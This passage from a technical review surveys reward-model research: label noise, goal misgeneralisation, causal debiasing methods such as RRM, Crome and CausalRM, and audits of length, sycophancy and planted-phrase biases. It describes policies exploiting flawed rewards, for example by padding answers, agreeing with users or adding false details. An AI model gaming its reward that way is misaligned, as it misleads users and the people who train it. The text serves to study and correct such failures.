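Imperfect labels made the policies much worse, often without lowering test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, gave less weight to early parts of a run, skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, or picked the wrong answer 10% of the time. Reward models trained on labels from the Bradley-Terry raters, or from those who skipped pairs, ranked held-out pairs at least as well as a model trained on perfect labels, yet they led to far worse policies. The Bradley-Terry labels differed from the true ranking in under 3% of pairs.

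Comparing learned rewards more directly with the true reward can mislead in the same way, because a comparison that covers only the training data can favour the worse reward. On the states in that data, one reward model trained with noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained with perfect labels, but it was further away on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning.

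To study hidden features, the researchers withheld information about the food in the Feeding task from the reward model. Preference learning had worked better in this set of experiments, and with the food visible, the learned reward produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. With the food hidden, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food.

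A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. Spilling lowered its reward during training, so it could learn to hold the spoon steady by trial and error. But without that information, the reward model couldn't distinguish a spilled spoonful from a successful one. On Reacher, by contrast, a policy may need the arm's speed to stop at the target, but the reward model did better without it. The observations an optimal policy needs are therefore a poor guide to those its reward model should receive, and developers would have to select the two sets separately.

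Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near its training data by penalising it for reaching states that another network classified as unfamiliar. The policy learned to exploit that network as well, and performance got worse. They think other versions of the penalty might succeed.

### Choosing better comparisons

One remedy for missing the right comparisons is to collect them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Most of the recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model that learns to reward still water will give a high score to an agent that stands still anywhere. In the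 other three, the goal is usually in the same place or has the same colour during training but not during testing.

The IMPEC algorithm, which doesn't select features, starts with some ordinary comparisons, then repeatedly picks the run whose rank would be most informative about the reward model's weights. The rater answers enough questions to place that run in a ranked list. Each placement also implies many comparisons the rater didn't have to make, since a run that beats the fifth on the list must also beat the sixth.

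IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks with the same number of questions. The difference was clear in only one task and suggestive in three. Every method did badly in a task where the agent must find the right door. Most of the improvement came from fewer complete failures. Over 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

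On one task, the ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, which started with 150 and asked 300 questions in total. Much of the confusion therefore came from having too few informative comparisons, and more data of the same kind could eventually supply enough of them.

The method needs no list of spurious features, but it can only rank runs that someone has already recorded. If no run showed still water away from the goal, ranking the recorded runs more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues also warn that errors in the rater's answers could harm the method, since one misplaced run makes many comparisons wrong. They kept such errors rare, but the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier contain cycles that no ranked list can represent.

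### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

Even a perfect reward may not lead an agent to learn the right goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent if and only if it collected a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this as an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI learns a goal that looks correct in training but later proves wrong. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward itself was wrong, and the policies optimised it.

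In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level predict the reward equally well. Feature selection couldn't choose between them using only those levels, so the agent's goal depends on which cue the network happens to learn.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines that choice. They trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one the agents reached first. They trained 108 agents this way, some on one goal and others on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects.

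The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. This agrees with earlier findings about the type of image-processing network the agents used.

Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce different preferences. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a simple model of how a few values change during training, so the results aren't arbitrary, but they depend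 on the network and its training history as well as on the reward.

Training levels that separate the two cues would help, even if they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes in which a mouse must find cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, but in a chosen fraction of levels its position is random. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does well when the other levels are rare. *Minimax regret* training instead tries to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any level. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls far short whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels count heavily however rare they are. The method still requires some levels with the cheese elsewhere, and a reward that correctly records whether the mouse found it.

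## Language reward models trained to ignore non-causal features

In the robot simulations, researchers could delete an input that the reward shouldn't depend on. A language reward model takes text as input and has no separate input for length or flattery. Developers who want the model to ignore such features have to change its training data, its loss or its internal computations. Several methods published since 2024 do this using ideas from causal inference. Each needs a rule for sorting features into causal and spurious, and the rule usually comes from the researchers or another language model, not from the data.

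### Features that don't depend on the prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, separate features that depend on the prompt from features that don't. Their causal graph is:

```
prompt and both answers → contextual signal → label
both answers → artifact → label (the unwanted arrow)
```

The *contextual signal* measures how much better one answer meets the prompt than the other does. The *artifact* is everything about the two answers that is unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary comparisons can't always show whether the unwanted arrow exists. If the artifact and the signal are perfectly correlated, a model that uses both fits the labels just as well as one that uses the signal alone.

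The RRM method (for "robust reward model") therefore adds comparisons that use answers written for other prompts. Take one prompt with its two answers, and borrow the four answers to two other prompts picked at random. The six answers form 15 pairs:

- one original pair, which keeps its label
- eight pairs of an own answer and a borrowed answer, in which the own answer wins
- six pairs of borrowed answers, which count as ties.

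In the extra training pairs, Liu and colleagues label a prompt's own answer as better than one borrowed from another prompt. They do this even if raters had rejected the prompt's own answer, because they assume it was at least an acceptable reply. The chosen answer is longer in around 60% of the original pairs. The extra pairs weaken this link between length and winning, because a prompt's own answers are on average no longer than borrowed ones.

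They started with 700,000 comparisons and added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged badly, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers that were 29% shorter. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but after a statistical correction for length it rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, also found that pairing answers across prompts was effective.

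However, a model could fit all 15 pairs and still reward length. Suppose its score is relevance × (quality + length), where relevance is 1 for a prompt's own answers and 0 for borrowed ones. Own answers then beat borrowed ones, and borrowed answers tie at zero, but the longer of two equally good relevant answers still scores higher. A policy that stays on topic would therefore score higher by padding its answers. In the experiments, removing the ties only lowered the length-corrected win rate from 52.5% to 51.7%.

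The rule can also misclassify features. An answer without insults is better for almost any prompt, but the rule classifies the absence of insults as an artifact. It also counts flattery that agrees with the user's stated opinion as signal, because that agreement depends on the prompt.

### Naming what to ignore

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, have developers name each feature that the score should ignore. In their graph, the named feature, such as length, shapes part of the answer and also biases the label directly. Ideally, an answer's score would stay the same if that feature had been different. Nobody can observe the same answer at another length, so they settle for making the score statistically independent of the feature. They sort answers into bins by length and minimise

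$$\text{usual loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. A second version makes the comparisons separately within chosen answers and within rejected answers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't guarantee the ideal. Scores can have the same distribution for long and short answers and still change when someone lengthens a particular answer. The penalty can also count against a perfect reward if length and correctness share a cause, as with the independence requirement discussed earlier.

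To test the method on sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer in 80% of comparisons and in the rejected answer in the other 20%. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. That share fell to 63% with the simpler penalty and 20% with the second version. The phrase is true in these prompts because the user always suggests the correct answer. The test shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that it makes a model prefer truth to agreement.

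In another test, they trained models to classify reviews using data that linked positive reviews to one subject, such as food. On restaurant reviews, both versions of the penalty nearly eliminated errors. On film reviews that mention comedy, the second version cut a measure of bias from 20.1 to 8.0 but lowered accuracy from 76% to 56%. The first, simpler version cut bias only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89%.

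Developers can also wait until after training to choose which features a reward model should ignore. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, chose length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. In their causal graph, an answer affects the score both directly and through certain neurons in the reward model. Their method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature across 500 examples. Whenever the model scores an answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, which is meant to leave only the direct effect.

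CIRM hardly changed RewardBench accuracy, which went from 89.0% to 89.1% for one reward model and from 86.7% to 86.8% for another. It helped more when the reward models labelled data for training a policy. One language model's length-corrected win rate rose by 4.4 points with the first reward model and 1.7 points with the second. But the second reward model's new labels favoured four of the five features slightly more than before, so weaker biases don't explain the 1.7-point gain.

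*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to edit a reward model using examples instead of measured features. Researchers pair good answers with answers that exploit the model, then use the pairs to find the directions in its final internal state associated with these exploits. They then remove the part of the scoring layer's weights along those directions. The edit needs no further training, and in tests on eight reward models it improved resistance to the exploits more than fine-tuning did.

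### Asking a language model for the causes

Listing spurious features only helps with the ones someone has thought of. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the causal features instead. In its causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer. The answer also has many spurious attributes, which nobody has to list. The paper's method, Crome, prompts the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the causal attributes for each question.

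In one of their examples, a user wants a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer has a table explaining how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet, and it ends by noting that there are other causes. The rejected answer leaves out most of the explanation and refers to a "Table 1" that the user can't see.

1. Gemini reads the question and both answers and names five attributes with weights: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).
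2. It lists what would raise or lower each attribute. Explaining how the gases trap heat, for example, raises accuracy.
3. It writes five worse versions of the chosen answer, one per attribute. The version with lower accuracy claims that the gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. In the resulting training pair, the original beats the worse version.
4. It writes five better versions of the rejected answer. The more complete one adds explanations, an example and a note about other causes. Here, the new version beats the original.
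5. A language model checks that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. Nine of the ten passed. The failure was a more concise version that had lost the table's header row.
6. Finally, the method places pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where they count as ties.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

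which is smallest when the scores are equal. Other pairs use the usual loss. As in RRM, the researchers kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged badly. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 comparisons, which came from UltraFeedback.

The table compares Crome's RewardBench accuracy with that of RRM trained on the same comparisons. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which one wins. The last two columns give Crome's change from RRM in percentage points.

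| Base model | Type | RRM | Crome | Safety | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 82.5% | 87.8% | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 83.5% | 85.5% | +10.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 82.0% | 83.2% | +7.0 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 78.2% | 80.8% | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 66.2% | 70.7% | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 67.0% | 72.5% | +9.9 | +4.3 |

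Crome's average was higher in all six settings, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, and its gains on safety were consistently large. It did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in three settings.

No step tests whether the five attributes affect the labels or the true reward. The abstract of the version published in 2026, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, acknowledges this by adding "(or the oracle deems to be)" when it calls the attributes causally relevant, where the oracle is the language model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B, the gain over RRM in the first row of the table fell by about half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points. They suggest that the remaining gain shows the strength of the causal method itself, but the drop shows that the choice of oracle also matters.

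### Rewrites that change too much

Crome's training pairs are supposed to differ in one causal attribute, but a language model that rewrites an answer often changes other things too. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rewrites sometimes made the text more formal or removed its HTML tags.

Their own example has the same problem. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat and the example about cleared forests. This also made the answer shorter and less complete, but the rewrite passed the check. A reward model that learns to prefer the original over this version might be learning to reward clarity, completeness or length.

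The theory behind Crome doesn't cover this case. Srivastava and colleagues prove that training on such pairs can recover the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. They call these assumptions idealised and say the guarantees only indicate how the method might work.

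The paper's practical solution is to use ties. If a rewrite for clarity also changed the length, the method can pair both versions with an unrelated question and label them a tie. The reward model then learns that the difference in length doesn't matter for that question. This requires no further rewriting, so it can't introduce new errors of the same kind. But it leaves the loophole described earlier for RRM. The paper explains that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant", so a policy that stays on topic can still gain reward by using them.

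They also tried making ties under the original question. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style, and the rewritten and chosen answers count as equal. This would close the loophole if the content matched exactly, but they found that it often didn't. Adding either kind of tie gave better results than training with only the upgraded and degraded pairs. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, while the rewritten ties did best on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning.

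### Letting the labels decide

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that splits the network's final internal state $h$ into a causal part $z_c$ and a non-causal part $z_{nc}$ without naming any features. In the paper's graph of an ordinary reward model, both parts affect the score. CausalRM removes the arrow from $z_{nc}$ to the score.

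The score uses only $z_c$. A second predictor tries to guess the label from $z_{nc}$, and training changes the split to make that predictor fail. A third component must reconstruct $h$ from both parts together, which discourages the network from simply throwing information away. For the causal part, the training objective approximates

$$\max\; I(z_c;\,\text{label}) - \lambda\, I(h;\,z_c),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The causal part should therefore reveal as much as possible about the label while retaining as little as possible of everything else.

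This resembles a search for the Markov boundary, since both look for the smallest description that can predict the target. But CausalRM learns a list of unnamed numbers, and no theorem guarantees that it finds the right ones. If raters like long answers, the objective also favours keeping length in the "causal" part, just as ICP kept it in the earlier example.

The method still improved accuracy on new comparisons, from 67.9% to 70.1% in mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% in dialogue. After reinforcement learning, the mathematics policy solved 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best rival method.

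Yang and colleagues also added a stock phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on comparisons where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. The objective alone doesn't explain CausalRM's smaller drop, because the phrase predicted the label in training and so should have ended up in the causal part. The limit on how much information that part retains may have helped, but the result doesn't establish that CausalRM identified the phrase as spurious.

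### Specified or selected

The methods differ in what people or models specify in advance and what training finds in the data. The last row describes ReCouPLe, from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026). It uses reasons stated with each preference, and increased reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times when the data changed.

| Method | Specified in advance | Found from data |
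|---|---|---|
| RRM | Researchers: only features that depend on the prompt should count | How much each feature counts |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | Researchers: a named feature to ignore | A score unrelated to that feature |
| CIRM | Researchers: five style features to ignore | Which neurons correlate with them |
| HARVE | Researchers: examples of exploits | Directions associated with the exploits |
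| Crome | A language model: attributes that should count for each question | How much each attribute counts |
| CausalRM | Researchers: only information that predicts the label should count | Which information that is |
| ReCouPLe | People giving feedback: a reason for each preference | How to score answers by those reasons |

Only CausalRM uses the data to choose features, and it chooses them based on how well they predict the label. CIRM also has a selection step, but that step only finds neurons that track features the researchers have already chosen.

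None of these methods runs Markov boundary discovery or ICP over an open set of features. Yang and colleagues list a few other causal methods for reward models. The closest to ICP, a 2024 method by Ovinnikov and colleagues, adds an invariance penalty to training, as IRM does, so it doesn't test subsets of features.

Crome could supply the missing list of candidate features. Developers could collect the attributes that its language model identifies across many questions and have the model score every answer on each one. They could then search those scores for the label's Markov boundary, or run ICP with different response generators as environments. The search could reject attributes that the language model wrongly identified as important to raters. But it would keep any that influence raters even if the designers don't want them to, and the scores would contain the language model's errors.

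### What the benchmark scores measure

RewardBench accuracy is the share of fixed pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model can rank a pair correctly because of a spurious feature if the better answer has that feature. Shinoda and colleagues checked this for length. One reward model, which ranked 86.7% of all pairs correctly, was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and only 78% when it was shorter. The overall accuracy doesn't show this gap, though the gap isn't an exact measure of dependence on length, because pairs with a shorter better answer may also be harder in other ways.

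High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The most accurate reward model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and scored 96.6%, but policies trained on its labels often did worse than policies trained on labels from much smaller models with bias correction.

Accuracy on the original labels can fall even as robustness improves. The pairwise version of Crome agreed with the labels on 74.0% of held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, against 75.2% for RRM, but it scored 72.7% on reWordBench, against 64.7% for RRM. As with the length correction described earlier, the lower agreement could mean that Crome stopped using features that shouldn't count or that it lost some useful information.

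Best-of-$N$ tests add some optimisation against the reward model. A language model writes $N$ answers, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a judge evaluates the pick. With $N=32$, Crome's picks beat RRM's in 45% of comparisons and lost in 22%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 was the judge and was told to focus on content over style and length, so it applied much the same standard as the language model that wrote Crome's training pairs. The test would miss any bias the two share. It also covers only answers that the original model would already write. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can move much further from that model's behaviour, like the simulated arm that learned to spin.

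In a safety test by Srivastava and colleagues, harmful requests succeeded more often as $N$ increased, whichever reward model selected the answers. Between $N=2$ and $N=32$, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with an ordinary reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, the smallest increase. The selected answers also refused fewer harmless requests as $N$ grew, so all three reward models may simply score compliant answers higher.

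Planted features give more direct evidence because the researchers know they are irrelevant. Liu and colleagues added a stock phrase to 10% of chosen answers in training, then inserted it at random into new answers. Best-of-$N$ selection picked answers with the phrase less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model. This test covers only the planted feature, and correcting one bias can strengthen another. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a length penalty from one reward model's scores led to a policy whose answers were 22% shorter but contained about a third more exclamation marks.

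## Audits of what trained reward models respond to

Audits test which features of an answer affect a trained reward model's score. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this. Auditing a reward model is easier than finding out what raters respond to, because researchers can use the model to score any text as often as they like. The hard part is producing two texts that differ in only one respect.

### Association and controlled edits

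The simplest audit sorts answers by whether they have some attribute, such as a positive tone, and compares the average scores of the two groups. This measures an association. If the negative answers also contain more typos, the gap includes the effect of the typos, and tone can appear to have a large effect on a reward model's scores even when it has none.

A controlled edit changes the tone of an answer, leaves the rest alone, and scores both versions. This is the earlier distinction between seeing a variable and setting it, applied to the reward model instead of the rater. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to estimate as an average treatment effect. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute, and $X$ is the prompt, it is

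$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

An audit needs thousands of such pairs, so a language model usually writes them, and it tends to make unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. The difference in reward between an original and its rewrite therefore reflects both the attribute and these other changes.

RATE avoids this by comparing two rewrites. For an answer that has the attribute, GPT-4o removes it and then puts it back in a second rewrite. The estimate is the second rewrite's score minus the first's. For an answer that lacks the attribute, GPT-4o adds it and then removes it.

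One film review in the tests began with a vowel, was full of planted typos, and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also fixed the spelling. Comparing those two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this review is zero.

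Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. Correcting typos meets the first assumption, but changing length may not, since a rewriter may add facts when told to lengthen an answer and cut them when told to shorten it. The two versions would then differ in facts as well as length, and a second rewrite wouldn't cancel the difference.

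In the full test, the researchers took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They then audited several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, so some of the reported "length bias" came from the evaluation data. One of the models was designed to correct another's biases, including length bias. It had improved less than it seemed to, by RATE's estimate, and may have started to penalise complexity.

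Adding an attribute to answers that lack it may change the score by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding it is probably the better guide to how much reward a policy would gain by learning to produce the attribute.

### Biases that remain in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

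To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics questions, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the concise correct answers but usually scored the verbose ones above the wrong answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

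They also tried to remove each bias from the trained reward models. For each feature, they averaged a model's internal state over examples with the feature and over examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then removed that direction from the state before scoring.

| Bias | Size before correction | Effect of deleting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Significant in all five models, with different signs | Smaller |
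| Against expressions of uncertainty | Accuracy 22.6% lower on average when the correct answer is hedged | Smaller in all five |
| Position in a list of options | 2% to 28% deviation between positions | Smaller in three |
| Agreement with the user | Wrong suggestions favoured in 24% to 63% of cases | No clean improvement |
| Style of a particular language model | Correlation with score around 0.1 on average | Judged resistant to a linear fix |

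The test for agreement used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. Deleting the "agreement" direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always with harmful side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model favoured for an answer and whether the model could identify the right answer. Deleting the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Deleting only half of each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

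The evidence is stronger for some of these biases than for others. The uncertainty test adds a fixed phrase to an otherwise identical answer, so no rewriter can introduce errors. The style result is only a correlation between the score and how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others. Answers typical of a better model may be better, which would produce the same correlation.

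A reward model may inherit some of its preferences from the language model it was built from, rather than learn them from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) audited ten open-weight reward models and found that they differed along several dimensions of human value depending on their base model. A feature search over the preference data could not find the source of such differences, because it lies in the base model's earlier training.

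### Searching for biases nobody has named

The audits so far test attributes that a researcher chose. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose the attributes. The paper counts an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it.

1. A language model reads several answers to a prompt, along with their scores, and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
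2. Another model makes small edits to produce versions of each answer with and without the attribute.
3. The search keeps the attributes with the largest conflict between reward model and judge, a language model proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.
4. The surviving attributes face new prompts and three rewriters from different companies.

Both versions in a pair come from the rewriter, so errors common to both should cancel, much as they do in RATE.

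The researchers ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time and was one of the five models Fein and colleagues audited. The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a significance test for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest finding was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. A typo in one sampled answer led the search to test typos, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it further, then extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91, and finally triple spaces. A finding that matters more in practice is that when users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, though the judge preferred those versions in only 16% of pairs.

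To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards section headers, lists and openings such as "Sure". The first step often proposed the planted attribute even when they added heavy noise to the scores. It worked best when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many lacked it, so the search could miss a bias towards something that the sampled models rarely write.

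The judge determines which preferences count as biases. One of the 17 candidates was a preference for suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and many designers might want to reward that suggestion.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) also turns proposed explanations into tests. It used 50 pairs of answers to identify six likely biases in one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from these biases made three reward models more robust. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from a fixed list of attributes and selects which ones to correct for in each new dataset. It reports less verbosity and sycophancy in the language models trained afterwards.

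### Putting features into words

Other researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to describe the preference data or the reward model's internal state. This small network learns to rebuild a long list of numbers from a few active features in a larger dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, so a language model can describe the feature by reading examples that activate it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to seven preference datasets. They converted both answers in each pair into numerical summaries, subtracted one from the other, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. For each dataset, the autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

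They distinguish *measurable* preferences, the ways in which paired answers differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict the votes. If both answers in every pair have the same feature, the votes can't show whether people like it. Developers can therefore check positivity in practice by listing the measurable preferences before paying for any labels. In two of the datasets, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the measurable preferences differed. In one, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In the other, a single model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content.

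The votes also conflict between datasets, so developers who mix LMArena and HH-RLHF are training on contradictory labels. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, the strongest preference found there. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points.

Movva and colleagues checked the features in three ways. The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. None of these checks establishes that a feature caused the votes. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features are causal, and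 that a model can learn a feature either way.

Each estimate also covers only one feature and controls only for length, so a feature may look important because it occurs alongside another. A Markov boundary search over the 32 features would take little compute and could remove such redundant features. Deciding which of the remaining preferences to honour is a separate step. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena by relabelling examples in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, which improved safety results on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance.

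Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the dictionary into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, runs a language model up to its middle layer, converts the final internal state into sparse features $z_i$, and scores the answer as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,z_i.$$

Anyone can therefore trace a score to the features that produced it. For example, a feature described as "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one described as "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. As a check, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, and other scores barely changed. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the best model in their comparison, so the structure did not reduce accuracy.

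The check confirms that the weight controls the score, as it must in a weighted sum. It gives less evidence about whether the description is complete. The stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask" is among the texts that activate "ethical considerations." If that line adds to the feature's activation, a policy could raise its score by ending every answer with it.

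Sparse features have so far been less useful for discovering unknown biases. An early attempt, the 2024 LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, expressed doubt that its method could find spurious features over a large dataset without guidance. Wang and colleagues first looked for biases using sparse features, but had little success and turned to their search in plain language.

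### Removing one bias

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers correct a bias that an audit found in a reward model, then train a policy on the corrected model.

They first define the *reliance* of a reward model $\tilde R$ on a set of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$. Take the best linear approximation of the score over the audit distribution, the fixed set of examples used for testing:

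$$\tilde R = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i + \text{a remainder uncorrelated with every feature}.$$

The coefficient $g_i$ is the reliance on feature $i$. To remove a bias towards length, the developers subtract $g_i\phi_i$ from every score, where feature $i$ is length. On the audit distribution, this makes reliance on length exactly zero and leaves reliance on the other features unchanged, so the correction is guaranteed to pass the same audit. But reliance depends on the examples as well as the reward model, so it can be different on the answers that a trained policy writes.

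Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing a policy trained before the correction with one trained after it. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the policy's average use of any *other* spurious feature changed.

- **Success:** the true reward rises and no other spurious feature moves.
- **Contaminated success:** the true reward rises, but another spurious feature moves too.
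- **Substitution:** another spurious feature moves and the true reward falls or stays the same.
- **Overcorrection:** the true reward falls and no other spurious feature moves.

If nothing changes, the correction had no effect on the policy.

### Why a fixed audit set can't tell the outcomes apart

An invented example, based on the construction in their proof, shows the problem. The true reward is correctness, but the reward model adds up correctness, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations. The developers remove length from the score. Four teams then each use the corrected reward model to train a different starting model. If the features of a starting model's answers are normally distributed and $\beta=1$, removing length from the score changes the average of each feature by minus its covariance with length in that model's answers. Average length falls by 1 standard deviation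 in every case. The other features' non-zero correlations with length are all either 0.3 or -0.3.

| In the starting model, longer answers tend to be | Change in correctness | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
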